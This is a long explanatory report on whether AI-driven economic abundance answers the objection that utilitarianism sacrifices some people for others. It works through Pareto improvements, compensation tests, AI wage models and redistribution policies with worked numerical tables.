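# Does AI abundance answer the objection that utilitarianism sacrifices people?

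## What the sacrifice objection says and what a Pareto improvement is

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right act, law or policy is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's well-being equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave the theory its classical form in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain. The sacrifice objection, one of the oldest complaints against it, is that if only the total counts, making some people worse off can be right simply because others gain more.

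One reply to the sacrifice objection, which this report calls the abundance argument, comes from economics: advanced AI may make the world so rich that everyone can gain at once. A maximizer, meaning an agent (human or artificial) that always picks the option with the greatest total welfare, would then never have to sacrifice anyone. Whether the argument works depends on what exactly the critics object to and on what it takes for everyone to gain.

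### Adding up welfare

The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, gives the definition that most of the later debate uses. On the strict classical doctrine, a society is just when its major institutions produce the greatest net balance of satisfaction, summed over all its members. In symbols, if *u*₁ is the first person's welfare, *u*₂ the second person's and so on up to *n* people, total welfare is

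*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *uₙ*

and a maximizer picks whichever available option has the largest *W*. Take a society of two people, Ruth and Omar, with two policies open to it:

| | Ruth's welfare | Omar's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Adopt the new policy | 4 | 18 | 22 |

The new policy costs Ruth 6 and brings Omar 8. The total goes up by 2, so a classical utilitarian adopts it, and Ruth ends up with less than half of what she had. (The table takes for granted that one scale can measure both people's welfare. Utilitarians need that assumption, and many economists have tried to do without it.)

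As Rawls stresses, how the total is distributed does not matter in itself on this view, except that a more equal distribution breaks ties. A third policy that gave Ruth and Omar 11 each would tie with the new policy at 22 and win because it is more equal, but it would lose if it gave them 10.9 each. Distribution can still matter indirectly. If Ruth's poverty made her ill or made Omar afraid of her, the figures in the table should already include the welfare lost.

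The objection concerns liberty as well as income. Rawls's more serious worry is that, on utilitarian principles, a greater good shared by many could make it right to violate the liberty of a few. Utilitarians usually answer, as he reports, that rules protecting rights and liberties deserve strict respect because experience shows that breaking them nearly always lowers the total good. Rawls accepts much of this as a matter of fact. "It simply happens", he writes, that in a reasonably advanced civilization the greatest sum of good does not usually come from sacrificing people. But he objects that the utilitarian principle itself does not rule out such sacrifices.

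### Why my gain does not repay your loss

The objection rests on what philosophers call the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not make good a loss to another, since each has only their own life. Rawls reaches this idea by asking why anyone would find the utilitarian principle attractive. A person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later if nobody else is affected. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to society, setting one member's losses against another's gains. To show how, they imagined an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as the spectator's own and looks for the best overall balance among them. Rawls thinks this is a mistake because the spectator fuses many people into one, and a trade-off that is prudent within one life is no longer prudence when the loss and the gain fall on different people. He concludes that "Utilitarianism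 does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (p. 24 of the revised edition, p. 27 of the original).

Suppose Ruth has a painful operation that lowers her welfare by 6 units this year and raises it by 8 next year. She may hate the operation, but by next year she has no complaint, because the loss and the gain are both hers and she ends up 2 units better off. The policy in the table also produces a loss of 6 and a gain of 8, but Ruth bears the loss and Omar receives the gain, so the policy never leaves Ruth better off.

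*One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020), a doctoral thesis on the separateness of persons, tests the same difference against ordinary judgment with a family example. A child has a painful disability, and treatment means moving to the city, where the child will lose friends and the comfort of the countryside. The parents need only ask whether the child's long-term benefit outweighs the short-term loss. If there are instead two children, and the disabled one gets the treatment while the healthy one bears the burdens of the move, comparing the benefit with the burden no longer seems to settle the matter. Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move even if the burdens to the healthy child are somewhat greater than the benefits to the disabled one. Separateness means that the parents have to consider each child's position, and doing so does not always favour leaving people as they are.

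The objection is older than Rawls. Steuwer traces it to Richard Price, who asked in 1758 how a principle of public happiness could distinguish giving one being more enjoyment than suffering from making many people miserable so that even more could be happy. Price found the second shocking and saw no way for the principle to rule it out.

Robert Nozick put the point most bluntly, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He grants that people choose to bear costs for their own greater good, and asks why some should not also bear costs for the good of society. His answer is that there is no social being who could enjoy the benefit, only individuals with separate lives. Using one of them for the sake of others benefits only the others, and the person used "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice" (p. 33). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*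 finds nearly the same criticism of utilitarianism in Rawls and Nozick, with different conclusions. Rawls looks for principles that everyone would agree to under fair conditions, while Nozick infers side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person however much good would come of crossing them.

The same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that both men argue too quickly, because a utilitarian need not believe in a social being or fuse different people into one. She can start from the claim that it is rational to bring about the greatest net benefit, whoever receives it, and treat individual prudence as the special case in which only one person is involved. Against her, Rawls and Nozick have to defend the further claim that gains can offset losses within a life but not across lives. Even if no gain to Omar can offset Ruth's loss, it does not follow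 that whoever imposes the loss wrongs her. Nozick believes that imposing it does wrong her, and his side constraints depend on that belief.

Utilitarians also have a direct answer. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* (Chappell and Meissner 2023), a chapter of an online textbook sympathetic to utilitarianism, replies that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. Utilitarians can ask Ruth to accept a loss without pretending that Omar's gain is hers, because they are denying that she may veto every policy that sets her back. The chapter quotes Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who say that anyone in favour of taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts making one person worse off to benefit another. This reply seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to Rawls, whose own principles can require the rich to give things up without compensation.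 If no uncompensated loss were ever permissible, hardly any government could act. Most critics want a narrower restriction than that, and they disagree about whether the fault lies in the missing compensation, in treating people as replaceable or in adding up gains and losses across people.

A utilitarian might hope to avoid this argument. If there were always an option that let Omar gain without Ruth losing anything, nobody would need to decide whether his gain could justify her loss. Economists call a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement.

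### When everyone gains, and when everyone could

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. To identify one, we only need to know whether the change makes each person better or worse off, so we don't need a common scale of welfare.

Suppose Ruth and Omar each earn 30,000 a year, and a new machine arrives that can raise their combined income to as much as 90,000. For now, assume that each cares only about their own income. Four of the possible outcomes, in thousands:

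| Outcome | Ruth | Omar | Combined income | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 30 | 60 | – |
| Cautious use | 32 | 50 | 82 | Pareto improvement |
| Full use, no payment | 20 | 70 | 90 | Ruth loses 10 |
| Full use, Omar pays Ruth 15 | 35 | 55 | 90 | Pareto improvement |

Full use without payment is not a Pareto improvement, because Ruth loses. It is a *potential* Pareto improvement, which is a change whose winners could compensate its losers and still be better off, whether or not they do so. Omar gains 40 and Ruth loses 10, so any payment above 10 and below 40 would leave both better off than today. The last row shows one such payment. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging economic policies by whether such compensation is possible, and economists still call this the Kaldor–Hicks test. Full use passes the test even if Omar pays Ruth nothing and she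 still loses 10.

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. If Ruth and Omar can divide the 90,000 in any way they like and lose nothing in the process, the frontier consists of every division that uses it all up. One can draw it as a line:

| Ruth | 0 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 90 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 30 | 0 |

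Cautious use lies inside the frontier because it produces 8,000 less than the pair could have had. Every division in the second table lies on the frontier, including the two that leave one person with nothing, because being on the frontier means only that there is no waste. Neither person falls below today's income in the divisions that give Ruth between 30,000 and 60,000. This range exists only because the machine has raised the total. Without the machine, there would be 60,000 to divide, and only a split of 30,000 each would leave both at least as well off as today.

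All of these verdicts depend on a baseline, the situation we compare an outcome with when we say that somebody has gained or lost. Both people gain in the last row of the first table if the baseline is today. But suppose the machine has already been running for a year without the payment, and Omar has grown used to his 70,000. If that year is the baseline, the payment lowers his income from 70,000 to 55,000, so the same arrangement is no longer a Pareto improvement. Incomes alone cannot settle which baseline is right, and rival baselines have serious defenders.

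Any Pareto improvement in welfare raises the total, since at least one person's welfare rises and nobody's falls. But a change that raises the total may not be a Pareto improvement, because it can leave someone worse off, as in the example with Ruth's 4 and Omar's 18.

### From income to welfare

The objection is about welfare, but the machine produces income, so we need an assumption about how income affects welfare. The usual one is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of resources adds less welfare than the one before. For example, an extra 1,000 pays for heating in a poor household but goes unnoticed in a rich one. If each unit added the same amount of welfare, returns would be linear.

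A common way of making this exact is logarithmic utility. Let welfare be the base-2 logarithm of income, *u* = log₂ *y*. Then

log₂(2*y*) = log₂ *y* + 1

so that each doubling of income adds exactly one unit of welfare, whatever the starting point. Going from 15,000 to 30,000 adds one unit. So does going from 30,000 to 60,000, or from one million to two. The 15,000 that brings the first person a whole unit would bring somebody on a million about a fiftieth of one. Halving an income costs one unit by the same rule, so losses near the bottom weigh heavily. The curve keeps flattening but never stops rising. A rich person always gains something from more money.

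Under this assumption the machine's outcomes line up differently by welfare than by income:

| Outcome | Change in Ruth's welfare | Change in Omar's welfare | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious use | +0.09 | +0.74 | +0.83 |
| Full use, no payment | −0.58 | +1.22 | +0.64 |
| Full use, Omar pays Ruth 15 | +0.22 | +0.87 | +1.10 |

Full use without payment produces 8,000 more income than cautious use but less welfare, because so much of the income goes to the person who needs it less. A maximizer with all three options would choose full use with payment, and Ruth would have nothing to object to. But if the only options are today's situation and full use without payment, the maximizer chooses full use, and Ruth loses a third of her income. Diminishing returns make such sacrifices harder to justify by total welfare, but they do not rule them out.

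### What AI abundance means

AI abundance is an economy in which machines do most of the work people are now paid to do, and total output is many times today's. People disagree about how near it is. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, models three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth. On the extreme path, it performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output grows by 15 percent a year. The median answers in the paper's survey of US adults fit a path in between, in which AI makes output 8 percent higher by 2030.

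None of the three paths reaches abundance by 2030. But if growth of 15 percent a year lasted, output would double every five years and increase tenfold in about seventeen. At 2 percent a year, a tenfold increase would take more than a century. On the logarithmic assumption, a tenfold rise in everyone's income would add about 3.3 units to each person's welfare, rich or poor. However, these growth rates describe total output, which can rise tenfold while some people's incomes fall.

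## The argument that AI wealth makes sacrifice unnecessary

In the machine example, full use without payment gave Ruth 20,000 of the 90,000 that she and Omar produced, a little over a fifth, and left her poorer than before. If the machine had raised their combined income to 600,000, the same fraction would have brought her about 133,000, more than four times what she started with. The division would be no fairer, yet she would be richer because the total had grown so much. The abundance argument starts from this arithmetic, but it needs several more steps to reach a conclusion about utilitarianism.

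### Five premises

Few if any authors assert the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from people who hold parts of it.

1. *Size.* AI can enlarge total resources so much that everyone could have more than they have now.
2. *Delivery.* The gains reach everyone.
3. *Measure.* Being richer means being better off in what matters.
4. *Choice.* A maximizer would pick an outcome in which everyone gains.
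5. *Relevance.* The sacrifice objection applies only where someone ends up worse off than before.

If all five hold, a maximizer in a world of AI abundance sacrifices nobody, and the sacrifice objection has nothing to complain of there.

Size and Measure together amount to the claim that a Pareto improvement in welfare is available, and Delivery is the claim that it happens. Choice connects that improvement with utilitarianism, and Relevance turns a forecast about the economy into an answer to a moral objection. Delivery and Choice are distinct claims, though they would be equivalent if a maximizer ran the whole economy, since its choice would then settle who gets what. At present, governments, firms and private owners control the world's resources, and hardly any of them are maximizers. As long as that is so, Delivery has to hold independently of Choice.

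Most of the support comes from writers on AI who are not trying to defend utilitarianism. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, assumes Size and argues that rivals who expect great wealth have less reason to fight over it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, also assume Size, and they treat Delivery as something policy should secure. They say they are not arguing for any particular ethical theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give reasons for believing Size but add that shared abundance "isn't guaranteed".

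The premise Measure, that welfare rises with resources, is usually assumed without being stated. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom come closest to defending Choice when they compare three policies for dividing vast resources between humans and digital minds. Relevance is part of the defence of utilitarianism. It resembles a reply about liberty that Rawls attributes to utilitarians, that violating people's rights almost never raises total welfare in practice.

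### Drexler's two parties

Drexler first made his case in a talk at an effective altruism conference, and set it out again in a 2024 essay with the same title, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. In his example, two parties each hold half of a fixed stock of resources. Their interests are directly opposed, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Drexler then supposes that the stock grows, and asks how much either party still has to gain by grabbing most of it.

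Like the earlier machine example, the model measures welfare by the logarithm of resources. If the stock grows by a factor *g* and a party that began with half ends up with a share *s*, its welfare changes by

ln(*g* × *s* / 0.5)

With thousandfold growth, a party that takes half has 1,000 times what it had, and gains ln 1000 = 6.91. A party that takes 90 percent has 1,800 times what it had and gains ln 1800 = 7.50, while the other party, with the remaining tenth, has 200 times what it had and gains ln 200 = 5.30. (These are natural logarithms, so a doubling counts as 0.69 and not as 1. The choice of base doesn't affect any comparison.) The same sum for smaller amounts of growth gives this:

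| Growth of the stock | Each party, if they split it evenly | The party that takes 90% | The party left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.59 | −1.61 |
| 50 percent | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000-fold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

The last column carries most of Drexler's point. With 50 percent growth, the party left with a tenth loses 70 percent of its holdings. With thousandfold growth it is far richer than before, even though it has come off badly in the division. A tenth is enough to break even once the stock has grown fivefold, and after thousandfold growth a twentieth of one percent would do. Drexler calls the region in which all parties gain hugely "Paretotopia". (A party whose share is zero loses everything however much the stock grows.)

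Drexler also claims that greed becomes less tempting, but the table supports this claim less well. Taking 90 percent is worth 0.59 more than taking half in every row, because ln 1.8 is 0.59 whatever the size of the stock. This difference shrinks only as a share of the greedy party's total gain, from 100 percent with no growth to 59 percent with 50 percent growth and 8 percent with thousandfold growth.

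In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Drexler more or less admits that the logarithm alone doesn't support the argument. For someone living on $100,000 a year, the logarithm assigns the same value to doubling that to $200,000 as to getting $200 million instead of $100 million, but most people would care much more about the first. Drexler concludes that the value people see in an outcome depends on their situation when they consider it, and that a fixed function of resources cannot capture this. The argument therefore also needs a claim about how people see their prospects.

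One could build the claim into the welfare function by capping welfare. Suppose welfare is 1 − 1/*y*, where *y* is a party's holdings as a multiple of what it has today, so that nobody can gain more than one unit. Taking 90 percent rather than half then adds 0.44 units with no growth, but only 0.0004 with thousandfold growth. On this assumption, a very rich party gains almost nothing by being greedy. But the welfare lost by an uneven division also shrinks by a factor of a thousand, so a maximizer would hardly care how two very rich parties divided their wealth.

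Risk makes the shrinking fraction matter even on the logarithmic scale. As Drexler says, greed provokes conflict, and the grab may fail. Suppose a party can either take half for certain or try for 90 percent and end up back where it started if it fails. With 50 percent growth, the attempt is a bad bet only if the chance of failure is above 59 percent, but with thousandfold growth, an 8 percent chance is enough. The more there is to share, the less risk a selfish party should run to get more than its share. I think this is the soundest part of the case, although it requires rivals who are able to resist.

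MacAskill and Moorhouse apply similar reasoning to the United States and China. Before anyone knows who will build superintelligence first, each side should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, so both have a reason to sign an agreement to share. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason. The incentive Drexler describes is strongest for people who don't yet know whether they will win.

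A maximizer, by contrast, compares totals and has no share of its own to protect. With thousandfold growth, the even split adds 13.82 to total welfare and the 90–10 split adds 12.79, a difference of 1.02. The difference is the same with 50 percent growth or no growth. A maximizer that can divide the stock as it likes therefore prefers the even split at every level of wealth, and growth gives it no further reason to share.

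With enough growth, the maximizer's preferred outcome leaves no one worse off than today. Suppose one party starts with 90 percent of the wealth and the other with 10. If total wealth stays fixed, the maximizer divides it equally, and the richer party loses almost half of what it had. If total wealth grows more than 1.8-fold, the same equal split leaves both parties better off. More generally, an equal division benefits a person with *k* times the average holdings only if the economy grows more than *k*-fold, so somebody with a thousand times the average would just break even in Drexler's scenario. Drexler instead envisages AI ending poverty while relative wealth stays the same, so that billionaires build starships and the global poor have orbital spacecraft. Everyone gains there too, but a maximizer who takes welfare to be logarithmic in wealth, and who could distribute wealth freely, would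 not choose that outcome.

The 2024 essay describes Paretotopian outcomes as ones where "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off". Drexler wants to give powerful rivals a reason to cooperate, and the exceptions allowed by "almost" do little to weaken that reason. But the sacrifice objection is about the people in those exceptions. Drexler also sets aside the disruption that new technology will bring, and concedes that people may still compete for status and for power over others after scarcity ends.

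### What 5 percent of world output would buy

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate what Delivery could cost. In a passage headed "Cornucopia", they imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of its output would pay every human being a basic income of $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and entertainment. They argue that the case for a basic income would then be stronger than it is now, because the payment would be more generous, take a smaller share of output and discourage work less.

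The calculation uses figures for 2017 and 2018. Paying $40,000 to each of 7.6 billion people costs $304 trillion a year. For that to be 5 percent of world output, output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. It was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poor countries. So the economy would have to be roughly 50 to 75 times as large, which means doubling about six times.

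For 2026, the International Monetary Fund gives both measures of output in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people:

| | Original figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of $40,000 for everyone | $304 trillion | $332 trillion |
| Output of which that is 5 percent | $6.1 quadrillion | $6.6 quadrillion |
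| Growth needed, at market exchange rates | 75-fold | 53-fold |
| Growth needed, at purchasing power parity | 48-fold | 30-fold |

Inflation is a good part of the reason the goal looks much closer than it did, since $40,000 buys less in 2026 than it did in 2018. The IMF's inflation-adjusted growth rates imply that world output has grown by only 26 to 31 percent since 2017, depending on the measure. For the income to buy what it would have bought then, the economy still has to grow about 40- to 65-fold. Five percent of world output in 2026 would give each person about $760 a year at market exchange rates.

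In a world that rich, a little generosity could do a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a state so wealthy that 0.1 percent of its output would secure an excellent life for everybody on Earth. Whether such a state gives 0.1 percent or 10 percent matters far less than whether it gives anything at all. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If they are right, Delivery does not require the owners of AI to be especially kind, as long as they are not wholly indifferent.

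A maximizer gives weight to everyone's welfare, but it will spend the 5 percent on existing people only if no other use would produce more welfare. Whether that condition holds is a question about Choice, which cannot be answered from the price of a basic income.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue from fairness. Building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, and they think she is owed a share of the benefits in return. They offer this as a goal for policymakers and don't predict that she will get her share. They warn that AI could shift income from wages to capital, which is more unevenly owned, and that in the extreme case a single person or organization might own everything.

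### How much growth the argument needs

Read literally, Size is almost trivial. Ignoring population growth, an economy that grows by 3 percent a year could make everyone 3 percent richer each year if the gains were divided in proportion to what people already have. The faster total resources grow, the worse the division can be before anybody falls below their present level, so a strong version of Size, with very fast growth, makes Delivery easier to believe.

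The table below shows how long different amounts of growth would take at 3.1 percent a year, the IMF's forecast for 2026, and at 15 percent, the rate on the extreme path that Korinek and colleagues modelled. The last column gives the annual rate needed to achieve each amount of growth in twenty years.

| Growth | What it would allow | Years at 3.1% | Years at 15% | Rate needed for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
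| 5-fold | Drexler's party with a tenth breaks even | 53 | 12 | 8% |
| 40-fold | The $40,000 income, lower estimate | 121 | 26 | 20% |
| 65-fold | The $40,000 income, higher estimate | 137 | 30 | 23% |
| 1,000-fold | Drexler's main scenario | 226 | 49 | 41% |

At the ordinary growth rate, many people alive now would live to see the economy grow fivefold, but almost all of them would die before it could pay for the basic income. Even the extreme path would have to continue for decades past 2030 to pay for it. Some people expect much faster growth. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. If it doubled every year, it could pay for the basic income in about six years.

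Better technology alone probably wouldn't produce the fivefold growth in the table's first row. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. But they estimate that over the past century such progress raised average incomes by about 1 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 2.7 over a hundred years. That would be a huge gain for a single decade, but still less than fivefold. The rest has to come from what they call an industrial explosion, in which AI and robots supply the labour, perhaps with thousands of assistants for each person. The strong form of Size therefore requires that machines take over physical work as well as research, and that no other limit, such as energy or regulation, holds back production for long.

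None of this shows that the strong form is false. The world economy has never grown by 20 percent a year for two decades, but it has also never had machines that can do nearly all human work. Size is best treated here as a serious possibility that becomes more plausible over longer periods.

### What developers have said about sharing the gains

AI companies have begun to talk about Delivery in public. In April 2026, OpenAI released policy proposals for the transition to superintelligence. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes their purpose as "ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone" and calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

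The central proposal is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The Decoder reports that the fund would pay proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, and that OpenAI also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. The company has since begun to fund outside research. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists several projects, including a comparison of ways to spread ownership, from employee shareholding to social wealth funds.

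These documents support Delivery less than their language suggests. OpenAI can recommend taxes and a national fund, but only governments can create them. The proposals also rest on the assumption that the gains will not reach everyone unless the rules change, which is a reason to doubt Delivery as a forecast. And even with a payment to every citizen, someone who loses a well-paid job to AI may end up poorer than before.

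"Everyone" also includes more people than "every citizen". The calculation by Bostrom and colleagues covers the whole human population, and their fairness argument extends to everyone the technology puts at risk, but a national fund covers only the people of one country. If the United States set one up and other countries did not, the girl in Azerbaijan would share the risk and receive nothing from the fund.

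## Whether the losers would be compensated

A fund like the one OpenAI proposes would use money from people who gain from AI to compensate people who might otherwise lose by it. This works only if the payments are made, they are large enough, and money can make up for what people lose. Economists have studied compensation since the 1930s, but mostly the easier question of whether the winners from a policy *could* pay the losers.

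### Payments that nobody has to make

The Kaldor–Hicks test came out of a dispute about the Corn Laws, the British restrictions on imported grain that Parliament repealed in 1846. Repeal was expected to make bread cheaper for the public and reduce the rents landlords received. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call this a gain for the whole community only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, which Lionel Robbins had thought economists had no justification for doing. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that economists needed only to ask whether the winners could compensate the landlords, which didn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's. In his view, whether the government then paid the landlords was a political question. John Hicks developed the same idea later that year.

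In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can give contradictory results. Suppose Ruth and Omar live on grain and firewood, and either of them, if they had two units of one, would gladly trade the second for nine-tenths of a unit of the other.

| | Ruth has | Omar has |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2 sacks of grain | 1 load of firewood |
| New policy | 1 sack of grain | 2 loads of firewood |

Under the new policy, Ruth loses a sack and Omar gains a load of firewood. If he gave her nine-tenths of the load, she would prefer her new mixture to the two sacks she had before, and he would still have more firewood than he started with. The new policy therefore passes the test. But if it were already in force, a proposal to reverse it would pass too. Ruth would gain a sack, and by giving Omar nine-tenths of it she could leave both of them better off than under the new policy.

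Scitovsky's remedy was to count a change as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. The paradox cannot arise when money is the only thing that matters, as in the machine example. But AI would change what an economy produces as well as how much, so the test may not always show clearly whether the change is an improvement.

Even a clear verdict does not answer the sacrifice objection, because Omar's ability to pay Ruth 15,000 does not help her if he keeps the money. If anything, her complaint is stronger than if payment were impossible, because Omar could have left her no worse off and still kept most of his gain. The political philosopher Robert Goodin defends utilitarianism as a guide for governments in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, but he agrees that refusing to compensate people when the winners could afford it is itself a decision about distribution.

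Defenders of the test sometimes reply that someone who loses from one reform will gain from the next, so over a lifetime everyone comes out ahead without any payments. That may be true of many small reforms with unrelated effects. It is harder to believe of AI, because successive improvements could take income from the same people.

### What better AI does to wages

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which people build AI as well as use it. They sort workers by their relation to AI and pay no attention to skill as such:

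- Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as translation, routine coding and customer service.
- AI builders, such as machine learning engineers and system architects, make AI but could also work elsewhere, so other employers have to match what the AI sector pays.
- Other workers, including doctors, teachers and managers, use AI without building it or competing with it.

As AI improves, total output rises. Doctors' and teachers' wages rise in step with it, and builders' wages rise faster. Replaceable workers' wages fall in absolute terms. No firm will pay a translator more than the price of AI that does the same work, so her wage falls as that price falls. She can avoid unemployment by moving to work that AI has not taken over, but she will earn less there too.

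Retraining some workers does little to close the wage gap for the rest. While AI is spreading, the ratio of builders' wages to replaceable workers' wages depends only on how productive AI is and how people make it, not on how many workers are in each group. A translator who becomes an engineer earns an engineer's wage, but her move doesn't narrow the gap between engineers and the remaining translators.

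The wages of replaceable workers eventually stop falling only if those workers can do part of the work of building AI. In that case, their wages settle at a fixed share of output and start to rise again. With the numbers Jackson and Kanik use for their charts, the model implies that these workers get back to their old wage without transfers only when AI is about ten times as productive as when firms first adopted it. Total output has doubled by then.

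The arithmetic is simplest in a version without doctors and teachers, in which the two remaining groups are the same size, each earns half of all income before AI arrives, and only the builders make AI. Let *A* be the productivity of AI, with *A* = 1 the point at which firms begin to use it. Replaceable workers then earn 1/(2√*A*) and builders earn √*A*/2. Setting each group's starting wage at 100 gives the following figures, which come from working through the model and not from the paper itself:

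| Productivity of AI (*A*) | Replaceable workers | AI builders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 212 |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

In the last row, the economy is five times its original size, and half of its workers earn a tenth of their old wage. The early rows may matter more in practice. When *A* = 2, the replaceable workers have lost 29 and the economy has grown by only 12, so most of the builders' gain is income that the replaceable workers used to have.

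On the logarithmic measure of welfare used earlier, AI does not raise total welfare here, however much total income grows, unless somebody shares the proceeds. When *A* = 4, the builders' wage has doubled and the replaceable wage has halved, so one group gains one unit of welfare and the other loses one. The gains and losses cancel at every level of productivity, because one wage always rises by the same factor by which the other falls. This version leaves out doctors and teachers, who would gain.

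### How much tax it takes to leave nobody worse off

The builders always gain more than the replaceable workers lose, so a tax on the builders can restore a Pareto improvement. Jackson and Kanik consider two such taxes. The first would top up the replaceable workers' income to its old level, which in the simple case requires taxing the builders' wages at a rate of (√*A* − 1)/*A*. The second would divide the gains equally, which requires a rate of (*A* − 1)/(2*A*).

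| *A* | Tax that holds replaceable workers at 100 | Builders keep | Tax that shares the gains equally | Each group has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 112 | 25% | 106 |
| 4 | 25% | 150 | 37.5% | 125 |
| 25 | 16% | 420 | 48% | 260 |
| 100 | 9% | 910 | 49.5% | 505 |

The hold-harmless tax peaks at 25 percent when *A* = 4 and then declines. The shortfall can never exceed 100, because a wage cannot fall below zero, while the builders' wages keep growing, so a smaller and smaller fraction of them covers the shortfall. The equal-gains tax keeps rising towards 50 percent, because without it the gap between the two groups' incomes would keep widening.

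*Compensation and redistribution* (Goodin 2010) distinguishes between restoring people's earlier position and changing it, and the two targets correspond to this distinction. The abundance argument requires only restoration, and the model supports it to that extent, since preventing losses gets cheaper as AI improves. But the highest rates fall in the middle of the transition, when the economy has grown by only a quarter and few people would call it abundant.

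If a single company controls AI, it keeps the price up by restricting supply. The wages of replaceable workers then fall more slowly, but there is also less to share, and part of the gain goes to the company's profits. A tax on those profits alone covers the losses only once *A* passes about 5.9. Below that, the government has to tax the builders as well.

Several assumptions make compensation look easier than it would be. The model holds the supply of labour fixed, so taxing the builders does not reduce output, whereas real engineers might work less or move abroad. There is only one country, and its government can identify every winner and loser. Changing jobs takes no time and costs nothing. Everyone in a group also earns the same wage, so a payment that restores the group's income restores each member's. Some real translators would have earned twice the average, and an average payment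 would leave them worse off than before.

### Taxing the owners of machines

Most of the winners in this model are workers. Jackson and Kanik add that some of the gains may go to owners of land, energy or computing equipment, in which case the tax should fall on them too. If AI could do every job better than people, there would be hardly any wages left to tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the policies proposed for such an economy, assuming that AI remains under human control.

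Their conclusions follow from a claim about which input is scarce. Production needs software to make decisions and hardware to carry them out. Once software can do all the thinking and anyone with a computer can run more of it, chips and robots become the scarce input, and their owners' share of total income rises towards 100 percent. Policies that reach this hardware, or the income from it, keep working, while others gradually lose their effect.

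| Policy | Effect on inequality once AI does all the work |
|---|---|
| Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital income | A lasting fall, because it spreads ownership itself |
| A basic income funded by taxes on capital, chips or robots | A lasting fall, if the payment grows with capital income |
| Selling permits to build chips and robots, and paying out the revenue | Much the same as a capital tax, but harder to evade |
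| A basic income funded by taxes on land, energy or consumption | A smaller or less certain fall |
| A basic income funded by a "token tax" on the use of AI models | No lasting effect, because software's share of income shrinks towards zero |

Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income does little about inequality by itself, because paying everybody the same sum leaves the gaps between people as they were. Its effect on inequality depends on who funds it. They also note that no country has yet made a universal basic income permanent. In their view, basic capital has the advantage of growing automatically with the economy, but it works only if people cannot sell or accumulate their shares. Most of these policies would require governments to coordinate, because owners can move capital to a country that taxes it less.

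They measure success by inequality, which can fall even while some people end up worse off. If foreigners own all the AI used in a country, the income from it goes abroad. Inequality among residents may fall, because the richest people live elsewhere. But the country's total income is lower than it would be if residents owned the machines, and its government cannot easily tax the owners. It could still tax land and consumption or, under one proposal, require companies to pay into a fund in proportion to their local sales. If lost wages exceed what those measures can raise, the rest of the compensation has to come from other countries.

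### Whether the rich share when they can

Taxes would matter less if the winners gave voluntarily. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. As a person gets richer, her desire to spend more on herself fades quickly, while her desire to help others fades more slowly, since there is usually somebody else to help. Suppose she spends her first 10 million dollars a year on herself and gives away the rest. She would then give away 9 percent of an income of 11 million dollars and 99 percent of an income of a billion.

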